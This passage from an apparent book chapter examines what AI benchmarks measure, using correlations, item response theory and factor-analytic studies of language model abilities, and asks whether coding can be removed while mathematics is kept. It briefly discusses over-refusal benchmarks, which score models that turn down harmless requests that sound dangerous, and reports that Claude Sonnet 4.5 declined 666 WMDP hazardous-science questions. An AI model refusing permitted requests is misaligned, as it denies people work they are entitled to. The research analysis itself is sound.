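*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of this reasoning to language models so far. The researchers ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. The open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. Seventeen benchmarks covered capabilities, grouped into reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusal. Benchmark makers describe their targets inconsistently, so the researchers gave the same label to benchmarks with similar stated aims.

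They dropped eight benchmarks, which left 48. On four of the eight, the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones. On the other four, scores depended on whether a model answered in the expected form. One of those, bAbI, came with an instruction to reply in a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong, which is an almost pure case of method variance.

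For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Capability benchmarks labelled with the same concept agreed consistently, but they agreed just as well with capability benchmarks labelled with a different one. With summarisation left out, the average correlation within a concept minus the average between concepts was 0.00. The difference was −0.01 for models released before October 2024 and 0.00 for later ones.

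Many safety benchmarks didn't even agree with others meant to test the same thing. Within each of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, correlations between tests were often near zero or negative. The researchers don't conclude that these tests are badly made, because a safety concept may have several parts that need not go together, like the signs in a newborn's Apgar score.

Achievement in different subjects is also highly correlated in humans. Marsh and colleagues analysed 18,047 pupils in four countries and found that achievement in mathematics correlated at 0.68 to 0.71 with achievement in physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The four sciences correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.82. Mathematics was therefore slightly less correlated with the sciences than they were with one another, but pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in all of them.

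### One latent trait or two

Two benchmarks can rank models alike even if the models get there by answering different kinds of question correctly, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the test-taker and the question. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, each AI model $m$ has a latent trait $\theta_m$, each question $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$, and

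$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}.$$

The chance is 50 per cent when the trait equals the difficulty, and about 88 per cent when the trait is two units higher.

For each pair of benchmarks A and B, the researchers fitted this formula twice, once with a single trait $\theta_m$ for each AI model and once with a separate trait for each benchmark, $\theta_m^A$ and $\theta_m^B$. They held back a fifth of the answers, used each version to predict them, and repeated this ten times with different splits. Suppose one model is strong at A and weak at B, and another is the reverse. The single-trait version would predict mediocre results for both models on both benchmarks, while the two-trait version would capture their strengths and weaknesses. If every model that is strong at A is equally strong at B, the second trait doesn't improve the predictions. The comparison used the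 37 benchmarks on which every answer is either right or wrong.

They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The quantity of interest is the gain from the second trait:

$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}_{\text{two traits}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{one trait}}.$$

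The average gain from using separate traits was 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, this should be well above the gain for two benchmarks of the same kind. But the gain was 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and only 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues conclude that the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks don't measure distinguishable concepts. That seems right about "reasoning", which covers grade-school mathematics, law-school admission puzzles, common sense and the matching of database entries. "Knowledge" looks more coherent, since its tests agree more with one another than with the reasoning tests. But some of that agreement may come from a shared format, because all four knowledge benchmarks in this comparison are multiple choice, while the reasoning benchmarks mix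 multiple choice with short written answers.

### When the format matters more than the subject

The researchers tested how well a shared concept and a shared format predict the correlation between two benchmarks, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free response that had to match a set answer exactly, and free response graded by another language model. Shared format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for shared concept. When the researchers grouped the formats into just two, graded by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

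The effects of capability and grading method are hard to separate in these figures, because the benchmarks don't cover every combination of the two. The study used a language model to grade all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning benchmarks. The exception, a multiple-choice test of refusal, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests. This suggests that test format affects the grouping, but it is only one benchmark.

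The bias benchmarks give cleaner evidence because several of them measure both gender and race bias. If gender bias were a trait, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree more than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher for scores from the same benchmark than for scores from different benchmarks about the same group of people.

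Scores on two of the bias benchmarks were more closely related to other capabilities than to bias. BBQ includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (by 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.23). In the DecodingTrust fairness test, a model predicts from details such as age, race and education whether a person earns over $50,000, and loses marks for differences between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may show larger differences. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias (by 0.14), and models that knew more tended to score as less fair.

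### Refusal and over-refusal

The results did separate one pair of concepts, refusal and over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests. Over-refusal benchmarks give higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. The average correlation between the two kinds was −0.42. The gain from a second trait was 0.062, the largest for any pair of concepts, compared with 0.021 among refusal benchmarks and 0.010 among over-refusal benchmarks.

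The gain of 0.062 overstates how separate refusal and over-refusal are, however. In a one-trait model, more of the trait always means more correct answers, so the formula can't represent a trait that helps on one test and hurts on the other. Desai and colleagues point this out, and they reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour before comparing them with capabilities, but they mention no such step for refusal. General caution alone would produce much of the same pattern, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks for refusal and none for over-refusal. Caution can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation between the two scores would then be much closer to −1.

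### What there is on mathematics and coding

The study includes no coding benchmark, which limits its use to a team that wants to remove coding and keep mathematics. Its only mathematics tests are GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder problems, and it classes both as reasoning. MATH contributed 30 questions. The 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 both scored 10 per cent on them, although in an older evaluation the larger model had scored 26 per cent and the smaller 11. The two tests also differed considerably in method, since models were told to give a short worked solution for GSM8K but only the final answer for MATH.

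Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmark^2* that most mathematics benchmarks rank models similarly. The competition problems of AIME 2024 agreed less well with the others, at 0.62 to 0.71 on Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement. Ignoring ties, AIME and another benchmark put between 81 and 86 per cent of model pairs in the same order. Tests of narrower skills agree about as well. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated models' levels on fine-grained abilities from three benchmarks separately. For the nineteen abilities with enough questions in all three, the median correlation between estimates of the same ability was 0.66. That is decent agreement, but it leaves open whether estimates of different abilities would have agreed just as well.

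Coding tests seem to agree less with one another. *DevBench* (2026) compared six kinds of coding task across nine models and six programming languages. Scores for working out what a piece of code is for correlated at 0.74 with scores for continuing a pattern in code, but at only 0.16 with scores for using programming interfaces correctly. This fits the view that coding is a cluster of skills, some more closely related than others. But nine models is a small sample, and counting each model once per language doesn't produce 54 independent cases.

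The choice of models also affects every figure of this kind. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general strength and a skill specific to the test, and that the specific skills are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. If general strength varies a lot between the models, with a variance of 9, two tests will correlate at $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. Among models of similar strength, where that variance is only 1, the same two tests will correlate at $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, even though the skills are just as distinct. Desai and colleagues compared models of very different sizes and did not correct for general ability, which they list as a limitation. The missing correction alone could explain why the capability benchmarks failed to discriminate.

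### Does MMLU measure one thing?

A separate audit had far more data on a single test. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and people often read its total as a measure of general ability. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open models, using the benchmark makers' own division into STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and the rest. They used a two-parameter model, in which each question also has a discrimination $a_i$, the sharpness with which it separates strong models from weak ones:

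$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}.$$

When Paquin and Jain gave each model one ability for STEM and another for everything else, the two abilities correlated at 0.965. A second method, which split the questions at random and corrected for measurement error, gave 0.977. They stress that these figures are below 1 and that two abilities predicted held-back answers better than one. Both are true, but the improvement was tiny. Across some 700,000 held-back answers, it raised the probability given to the actual result by about 0.035 per cent per answer, and with this much data even a difference too small to matter much can be statistically reliable.

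Their more ambitious conclusion, that the total mainly reflects recall of facts and underweights reasoning, has weaker support. They measured nine features of each question's wording, such as sentence structure and how many names it contains, and checked whether these affect difficulty in the same way in both halves. Under the strictest test, only the density of names had a different effect. A high density went with harder questions in STEM and made no difference elsewhere. They also found that 22 per cent of the 50 best models overall were not among the 50 best at STEM, but the figure was the same for groups of subjects drawn at random.

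Every MMLU question is multiple choice, so the audit has two traits but only one method. This puts it in the same position as the team in the invented matrix that saw only the 0.78. The split between STEM and other subjects is also rough, since it counts college biology as STEM but not formal logic. The models that depart from the correlation are perhaps more informative than the correlation itself. The two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 83.5 per cent of models, but some models tuned for reasoning were much better at STEM, Qwen2-72B by 0.88 standard deviations. The correlation would have been lower on the same questions if developers had built more specialised models.

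### From agreement between tests to removal

Even if tests of reasoning and knowledge can't be told apart, it may still be possible to remove one without the other. The correlations describe differences between models, whereas a removal changes a single model. Scores can rise together across models because a developer with more money typically buys more training on everything. Similarly, the numbers of surgeons and cooks correlate across hospitals because larger hospitals have more of both, but a hospital can close its kitchen and still perform surgery.

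A model can be trained to have either mathematical or coding skill without the other. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on either worked mathematics or code, in some cases without any earlier training on ordinary language. In every case, the models trained on one failed to generalise to the other. These results don't show whether a model that learned both together keeps them separate, which is much harder to determine from test scores.

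Telling two capabilities apart in tests doesn't guarantee that one can be removed without affecting the other, either. Tests separated refusal from over-refusal better than any other pair of concepts, but a developer who trains a model to stop refusing will probably also change how it treats harmless requests that sound dangerous, because both behaviors depend partly on caution.

The matrix is more useful for designing the tests that follow a removal. Suppose a team measures coding by free response and mathematics by multiple choice, and only the coding score falls. The team may have removed coding ability, or it may have damaged the model's ability to write long answers. Testing both subjects in both formats would help it distinguish the two. The team also has to check for refusals, which can be mistaken for ignorance. Desai and colleagues gave 1,000 questions from WMDP, the benchmark of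 hazardous science, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted the 666 it declined to answer as wrong.

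## How many separate abilities do benchmark scores reveal?

Campbell and Fiske's matrix is easy to read with four tests, but 44 tests produce 946 correlations, too many for anyone to see which tests belong together. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved variables, called *latent factors*, that would produce the correlations. If mathematics and coding were separate abilities of language models, one would expect a factor for each. Several teams have run such analyses since 2023 and have found anywhere from one factor to eight.

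### From factors to correlations

The equation for a reflective construct, $x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$, has a single ability in it. Factor analysis allows several. Each AI model has a level on each of $C$ factors, and its score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{iC} f_C + e_i,$$

or, for all the tests at once, $x = Lf + e$. Scores and factors are on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. $L$ is a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and its entries are the loadings. When the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is simply the correlation between the test and the factor. The last term, $e_i$, covers whatever affects this test and no other: error, plus any skill that only this test requires.

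The method assumes that these leftover terms are unrelated to one another and to the factors. Two tests can then correlate only through factors they share. With uncorrelated factors, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \lambda_{ic}\,\lambda_{jc}.$$

A *general factor* is one that nearly all the tests in a set depend on. Suppose two tests each load 0.87 on this factor and share nothing else. Their correlation is then $0.87 \times 0.87 \approx 0.757$. The factor also accounts for about three quarters of the variance in each test, which leaves about a quarter for specific skill and error together. Correlations between tests can't separate these two, but a separate estimate of reliability can. If one of the tests has a reliability of 0.95, error accounts for 0.05 of its variance, which leaves about 0.19 for skill that the other test doesn't share.

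Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations. One common method, principal axis factoring, begins with a guess at how much of each test's variance the factors explain. It computes the loadings that best reproduce the correlations given that guess, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Principal component analysis is similar but has no $e$ term, so it summarises all the variance, including what is peculiar to a single test. As a result, one odd benchmark can dominate a component.

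### Two decisions the data don't make

Adding factors never worsens the fit to the correlations, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Kaiser's rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps only the factors that are stronger than those in the random data. The Hull method balances fit against simplicity. These rules can give different numbers of factors for the same scores.

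Even when the number is fixed, there are many equally good sets of loadings. Take two mathematics tests and two coding tests, with invented loadings on two uncorrelated factors:

| | Solution A, factor 1 | Solution A, factor 2 | Solution B, factor 1 | Solution B, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each mathematics test** | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| **Each coding test** | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

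Both solutions imply that tests of the same subject correlate at 0.80 and tests of different subjects at 0.48. In solution A, the factors look like general ability and a leaning towards mathematics over coding. In solution B, they look like mathematical ability and coding ability. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns one solution into the other. Any rotation $T$ leaves the implied correlations unchanged, because $(LT)(LT)^\top = LL^\top$, so we cannot use data to choose between the solutions, however much we collect.

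Researchers usually pick the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The popular varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated and, as far as possible, gives each factor strong loadings on a few tests and weak loadings on the rest. Other rotations let the factors correlate. If the two factors in the example correlated at 0.60, each test could load 0.89 on its own subject's factor and zero on the other. The same scores could therefore support either answer to whether coding is a separate ability.

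The analysis above is *exploratory* factor analysis, in which any test may load on any factor. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, researchers decide beforehand which loadings are zero and then check whether the remaining ones can reproduce the correlations. Enough zeros fix the axes, and the hypothesis can fail to fit the data. One common confirmatory design is the *bifactor* model, in which every test loads on a general factor and may also load on a group factor, such as coding, that is uncorrelated with the general one. Some ambiguity remains, because a bifactor model with general loadings of 0.69 and group loadings of 0.57 would reproduce the four tests' correlations just as well as the solutions above.

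### Three factors, then a general one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an early analysis of the scores of 29 models on 27 tests from HELM, a large public suite of benchmarks. The models ranged from 0.4 to 530 billion parameters. The Hull method suggested three factors, which the team allowed to correlate and named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in scores.

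Mathematics had no factor of its own. GSM8K and MATH loaded 0.96 and 0.86 on the reasoning factor, which also included abstract pattern puzzles. BBQ, the test of social bias that Desai and colleagues later found to track reasoning, loaded on the same factor. There was no coding test. The language modelling factor may partly be method variance, because three of its four main tests measured how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, while most of the other tests asked for answers.

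The factors fitted the data badly. RMSEA, a common measure of the gap between implied and observed correlations, was 0.26, and researchers usually want 0.08 or less. Burnell and colleagues got much the same three factors when they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, but that method can't correct for an unusual sample. Two of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored more than three standard deviations above average on reasoning, and no other model scored much above one. Those two models account for nearly four fifths of the variation in the reasoning scores that Burnell and colleagues list. The reasoning factor therefore mostly reflects what two closely related models did better than the other 27.

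In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They expected a general factor with four abilities under it, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human cognition: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. This confirmatory model failed because it gave two of the abilities negative residual variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but models with one and two factors both fitted poorly.

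They chose a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor for the reading and knowledge tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, compared with a typical 40 to 50 per cent in people. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. Part of the difference may come from the narrower range of tests, none of which involved spatial ability.

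The study again had no coding tests, but five of its tests were mathematical. These had no group factor of their own, although Ilić and Gignac added a link between two of them to improve the fit. A composite of statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96. Mathematics may be the best measure of a model's general ability, or the "general" factor may itself lean towards mathematics, since five of the six tests that loaded on it alone were mathematical.

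The mathematics tests also didn't correlate strongly with each other. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, one chosen to test quantitative reasoning and the other to test mathematical accomplishment. Correcting for the unreliability of these short tests raises it only to about 0.44. Each set correlated more strongly with an American history test than with the other set, at 0.60 and 0.50.

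### Eight skills, none of them mathematics

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found the most factors, extracting eight from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule together with a target of 85 per cent of the variance. They used language models to draft a name for each factor from a list of the tasks that loaded most strongly on it, then refined the names. These include "general NLU" (natural language understanding), "long-document comprehension", "domain QA" (answering specialist questions) and "precision and fidelity".

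Again, there was no coding test, and the two mathematics tests didn't form a factor of their own. MATH loaded 0.49 on a factor called precision and fidelity, on which a test of faithful summarising loaded 0.78. GSM8K loaded 0.46 on domain QA and 0.39 on precision and fidelity. Maimon and colleagues explain that mathematics and summarising are grouped together because both require exactness. They also report that the models scoring highest on precision and fidelity had all trained on synthetic worked examples in mathematics and logic, so this factor is perhaps the closest to a mathematical one.

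Some of the factors are weak. No task loaded above 0.38 on "social and ethical judgment", so that factor explains at most about 14 per cent of the variance in any task. Still, the eight factors were fairly stable. When the team left out 30 per cent of the models at random, the axes turned by less than 14 degrees, and leaving out any one task turned them by at most 2.4 degrees. But when the team extracted only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared.

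These results don't rule out a general factor. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which favours factors that load on few tests and so tends to split up a factor that loads on all of them. They argue that the factors reflect what the tasks demand rather than their surface form. But they also find that the tasks that load most strongly on a factor usually share an output format, which is classification for some factors and text generation for others. Difficulty also affected the grouping, often more than subject did. Tests on which most models did well tended to load on the same factor.

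### Mathematics and coding on the same factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) mainly presents a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology, but it also analyses scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis published for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Every benchmark loaded at least 0.76 on it.

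Neither mathematics nor coding had a factor of its own. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, loaded 0.870 on the same factor as the coding tests LiveCodeBench (0.926) and SciCode (0.922) and Terminal-Bench (0.834), which tests command-line tasks. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation between them that a single factor implies. By this calculation, LiveCodeBench should correlate slightly more with AIME (about 0.81) than with Terminal-Bench (about 0.77).

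The absence of a coding factor is some evidence against a separate coding ability, since three of the ten tests involved code and could have formed a factor. The absence of a mathematics factor is much weaker evidence, because a factor requires several tests that share something, and AIME was the only mathematics test. Any ability specific to mathematics would have gone into AIME's leftover variance, the quarter in the worked example.

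### Six structures on one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared several structures directly. It used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Because each benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, the researchers repeatedly drew a sample from every benchmark, fitted six confirmatory models to the sampled answers and combined the results. They also held back some answers to test how well each structure predicted them. The table shows RMSEA, the AUC for held-back answers and the average size of the prediction errors.

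| Structure | RMSEA | AUC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| General factor acting through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

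The most flexible structure, in the last row, had the best RMSEA but predicted held-back answers much worse than most of the others, probably because it had fitted chance patterns in the sample. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor structure, which did well on all three measures. The main evidence for its general factor is RMSEA, since six unrelated factors predicted the held-back answers almost as well. This is to be expected, because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are already a good guide to how it will do on the next question.

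Hardy and colleagues assigned one specific factor to each benchmark in advance, so any mathematics or coding benchmark would get its own factor. That factor could reflect the subject, the question format or the way the benchmark's makers write questions. To separate these, they would have needed several benchmarks for each subject. They did check whether the real grouping of questions into benchmarks mattered, by shuffling questions between benchmarks and refitting the models. Whichever structure they used, some questions remained correlated in ways the factors couldn't explain.

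### Safety tests have no such general factor

Factor analysis doesn't produce a strong general factor from every set of benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 192 models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's level on each benchmark, allowing for the difficulty of the questions, and then looked for factors in those levels. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent of the variation.

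Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked the models almost identically. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, as Desai and colleagues also found. An average "safety score" can therefore count one tendency twice and then partly cancel it. Almost all correlations between capability tests are positive, so the general factor there does reflect something about the scores.

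The study also indicates how much factors leave out. Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models so similar in ability that a 40-question test could not tell them apart. The two models in a pair still disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions.

### Is the general factor just size?

Scores on all kinds of tests rise with model size and training budget, so either could produce a general factor even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with the comprehension factor and at about 0.5 with each of the other two. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose with size at much the same rate across different benchmarks, architectures, contributors and kinds of tuning, while the rate for raw benchmark scores varied far more.

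Kearns argues that this makes the ordinary factor model unsuitable for language models. Psychologists developed it for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count. It can account for size only through its factors, so the strongest factor becomes a proxy for size. Scaling laws, which computer scientists use to predict performance from size, have a different fault. One version first reduces the benchmark scores to principal components and treats these as capabilities. It doesn't allow for measurement error, so these capabilities overfit the chosen benchmarks and are hard to interpret.

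Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches. In outline, with $N$ for the number of parameters,

$$f = s(N) + u, \qquad x = Lf + e.$$

Size affects the capabilities $f$ through $s(N)$, and the capabilities affect the scores. The term $u$ is the part of a model's capabilities that its size doesn't predict, so two models of the same size can differ in ability. A test can also measure that ability with error.

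Kearns fitted this model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of puzzles in language and reasoning. The model did better than the usual factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. The capabilities it estimated also predicted scores on tasks outside the fitted set more accurately than those from the scaling-law approach. However, BIG-Bench Hard is poorly suited to showing whether mathematics or coding has its own factor, because it isn't a battery of tests in those subjects.

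This is a good answer to the objection about parameter counts. A team that wants to remove coding should prefer factors with size taken out, because the removal leaves the model's size as it was. But the description of the general factor as a proxy for size looks too strong for some samples. A correlation of 0.54 means that size explains about 29 per cent of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, or roughly 35 per cent if the relationship may be curved. Suppose two tests load 0.87 on that factor and size affects them only through it. Each test then correlates at about 0.47 with size. Holding size constant lowers the correlation between the tests from 0.757 to

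$$\frac{0.757 - 0.47^2}{1 - 0.47^2} \approx 0.69.$$

Much of the agreement would therefore survive.

What survives isn't necessarily a single ability. Parameter count is only part of a training budget, and two models with 8 billion parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text, of very different quality. A developer with better data will tend to improve mathematics and coding together, and Kearns's model would credit that to $u$. To rule this out, researchers would need to know the amount and kind of training data for each model, which many companies don't publish. (The psychologists Godfrey Thomson and Han van der Maas also described ways in which many separate abilities could produce a general factor without any common cause.)

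### Thousands of models, far fewer independent ones

Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and submit the result to a leaderboard under a new name. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries are variants or mixtures of a few base models. This overlap makes a sample look more informative than it is. If a researcher listed every model ten times, the correlations would stay the same, but the usual formulas would give margins of error about three times too small. If the copies came from only one family, the correlations would also shift to reflect that family's strengths.

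Ilić and Gignac took more care over this than most. They began with 3,862 models and used a clustering algorithm to remove near-duplicates. Dropping models that had disappeared from the site left 2,415. For the final sample, they kept only one of any two models with the same number of parameters and similar names, measured by how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. The results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so obvious duplicates didn't create the general factor. The 591 models may still not be independent, because two people can fine-tune the same base model and give the results entirely different names.

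Hardy and colleagues dealt with the problem statistically by estimating how much of the variation in scores is associated with each contributor, architecture and type of tuning. Contributors accounted for about 9 per cent, more than architecture or tuning. "Contributor" here includes how well people document their work and what data they use, as well as their skill at training models. Such corrections help with the margins of error, but they can't provide data on kinds of model that nobody has built.

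### The same tests in different company

The factors depend heavily on the sample: GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were grouped differently in three studies that used different models and other tests. Burnell and colleagues assigned GSM8K to reasoning and HellaSwag to comprehension. In Ilić and Gignac's analysis, both loaded on the general factor and on no group factor. In Maimon and colleagues' analysis, HellaSwag went with general language understanding, while GSM8K was split between specialist questions and precision.

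Progress alone can cause such changes. Half of Ilić and Gignac's models solved fewer than 9 per cent of the GSM8K problems, so their scores barely distinguished them. The same happens once nearly all models solve nearly all the problems. Maimon and colleagues also fitted their factors to 48 older models and used those factors to reconstruct the scores of newer ones. The error was 0.10 for the older models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones, on a scale where each test's variance is 1. They interpret this as movement within the same set of skills, with no new dimensions. They may be right, but one would also expect errors of this size if the relations between the tests were changing.

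The choice of tests matters at least as much. Burnell and colleagues warn that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks in it, and that HELM may contain few kinds of task. Haznitrama and colleagues, for example, included among their own tests a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. That figure is imprecise because it comes from just ten models, but a set of benchmarks with more such tests might well have yielded a second factor.

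None of the four studies could have found separate factors for mathematics and coding, even if models do have two separate abilities, because three included no coding tests and Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis included only one mathematics test. A better study would use at least three tests of each subject, vary the format within both, and include models of similar size trained mainly on one subject or the other.

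## Why abilities that separate models need not be parts of a model

Suppose someone runs that better study and finds a single factor behind all the mathematics and coding tests. A developer who hoped to remove coding and keep mathematics might then give up, for reasons that look sound:

1. Factor analysis finds only a few abilities in benchmark scores.
2. Those few abilities are what each model consists of.
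3. A developer can therefore remove only those few abilities separately.

If the study had found a separate coding factor, the developer could have used the same argument to conclude that coding is removable. The argument's first premise is roughly true of the studies so far. The second is false, because factors describe how models differ, while removing a skill changes something inside a single model.

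### Einstein's intelligence

Borsboom and colleagues argue that test scores can't show that intelligence is a cause at work inside a person, as people assume when they say that Einstein could not have discovered $E = mc^2$ without extraordinary intelligence. A factor model of many people's scores implies only that a less intelligent person, tested in Einstein's place, would have scored lower, which is a comparison between two people. Inferring a cause inside Einstein from this is a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members. For example, genes may account for 90 per cent of the variation in height, but nobody's height is 90 per cent genetic.

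They also imagine Einstein answering a test question that asks for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. These steps involve perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence doesn't carry out any of them. Two people with equal intelligence can also fail the same question for different reasons, one because of a poor memory for patterns and the other because of trouble picturing a rotated shape.

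Changing one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. Platform shoes, for example, would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody has shown this for intelligence, and a simulation by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues suggests that we shouldn't assume it. They gave simulated people different internal structures, with one factor for some and two or more for others, and then analysed everyone's scores at a single moment. A model with one or two factors fitted very well, even when most of the individuals had some other structure.

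A factor that separates people might therefore also describe how each person varies, or it might do so for only some people or for nobody. Borsboom and colleagues find it "slightly embarrassing" that psychologists can't say which of these holds for intelligence or personality traits. The same uncertainty applies to a coding factor. Two models with the same score on it may have reached that score through quite different internal mechanisms.

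Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. The objection is more useful for language models than for people, because researchers can try to intervene on a model. If a coding factor causes coding scores, lowering it in one model should lower that model's scores. Benchmark data from other models can't replace this test.

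### Two imaginary populations of models

Imagine first that every model has one circuit for mathematics and another for coding, with no parts in common. (A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a task.) A developer with a larger training budget gets a better version of both. Write $B$ for the effect of the budget, and $m$ and $c$ for whatever else affects each circuit:

$$\text{mathematics} = B + m, \qquad \text{coding} = B + c.$$

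Let $B$ have a variance of 1 across models, and let $m$ and $c$ be independent with a variance of 0.05 each. The two scores then correlate at $1/(1 + 0.05) \approx 0.95$, and a researcher would report one ability on which both tests load about 0.98. Yet deleting the coding circuit from any of these models would leave its mathematics score unchanged. The developer spent the budget before the model was finished, and no part of the model corresponds to $B$. Lowering the factor itself would require training the model again with less money.

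A single circuit could serve both the mathematics and coding tests, even if models differ little in how good it is. If the circuit contributes a variance of only 0.1 to each score, and noise specific to that test contributes 0.9, the correlation between the scores is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1$. Mathematics and coding then look almost unrelated, although removing the circuit would ruin both scores.

Better measurement would solve part of this second problem. If the noise is random error, averaging 81 equivalent tests of each subject reduces the noise variance to about 0.011 and raises the correlation to 0.9. But if the circuit were equally good in every model, it would contribute no variance, and more tests would not reveal it. Reading is probably close to this among strong models. They all read exam questions well, so reading hardly separates them, but a model that lost the ability to read would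 fail every exam.

### Overlapping bonds

The first imaginary population has a common cause outside the models. Two older theories from psychology explain positive correlations without any single cause.

Charles Spearman took the pattern of correlations between mental tests as evidence for one general ability, the general factor. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, replied that this evidence was compatible both with a common element and with none, and used dice throws to imitate the tests. In the theory that grew out of this, each test draws on a random sample of the mind's many elementary processes, or "bonds", and tests correlate because their samples overlap.

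The mathematics is short. Suppose there are $N$ independent bonds of equal importance, and test $i$ uses a share $p_i$ of them. Two tests then have $N p_i p_j$ bonds in common on average, and their correlation is about

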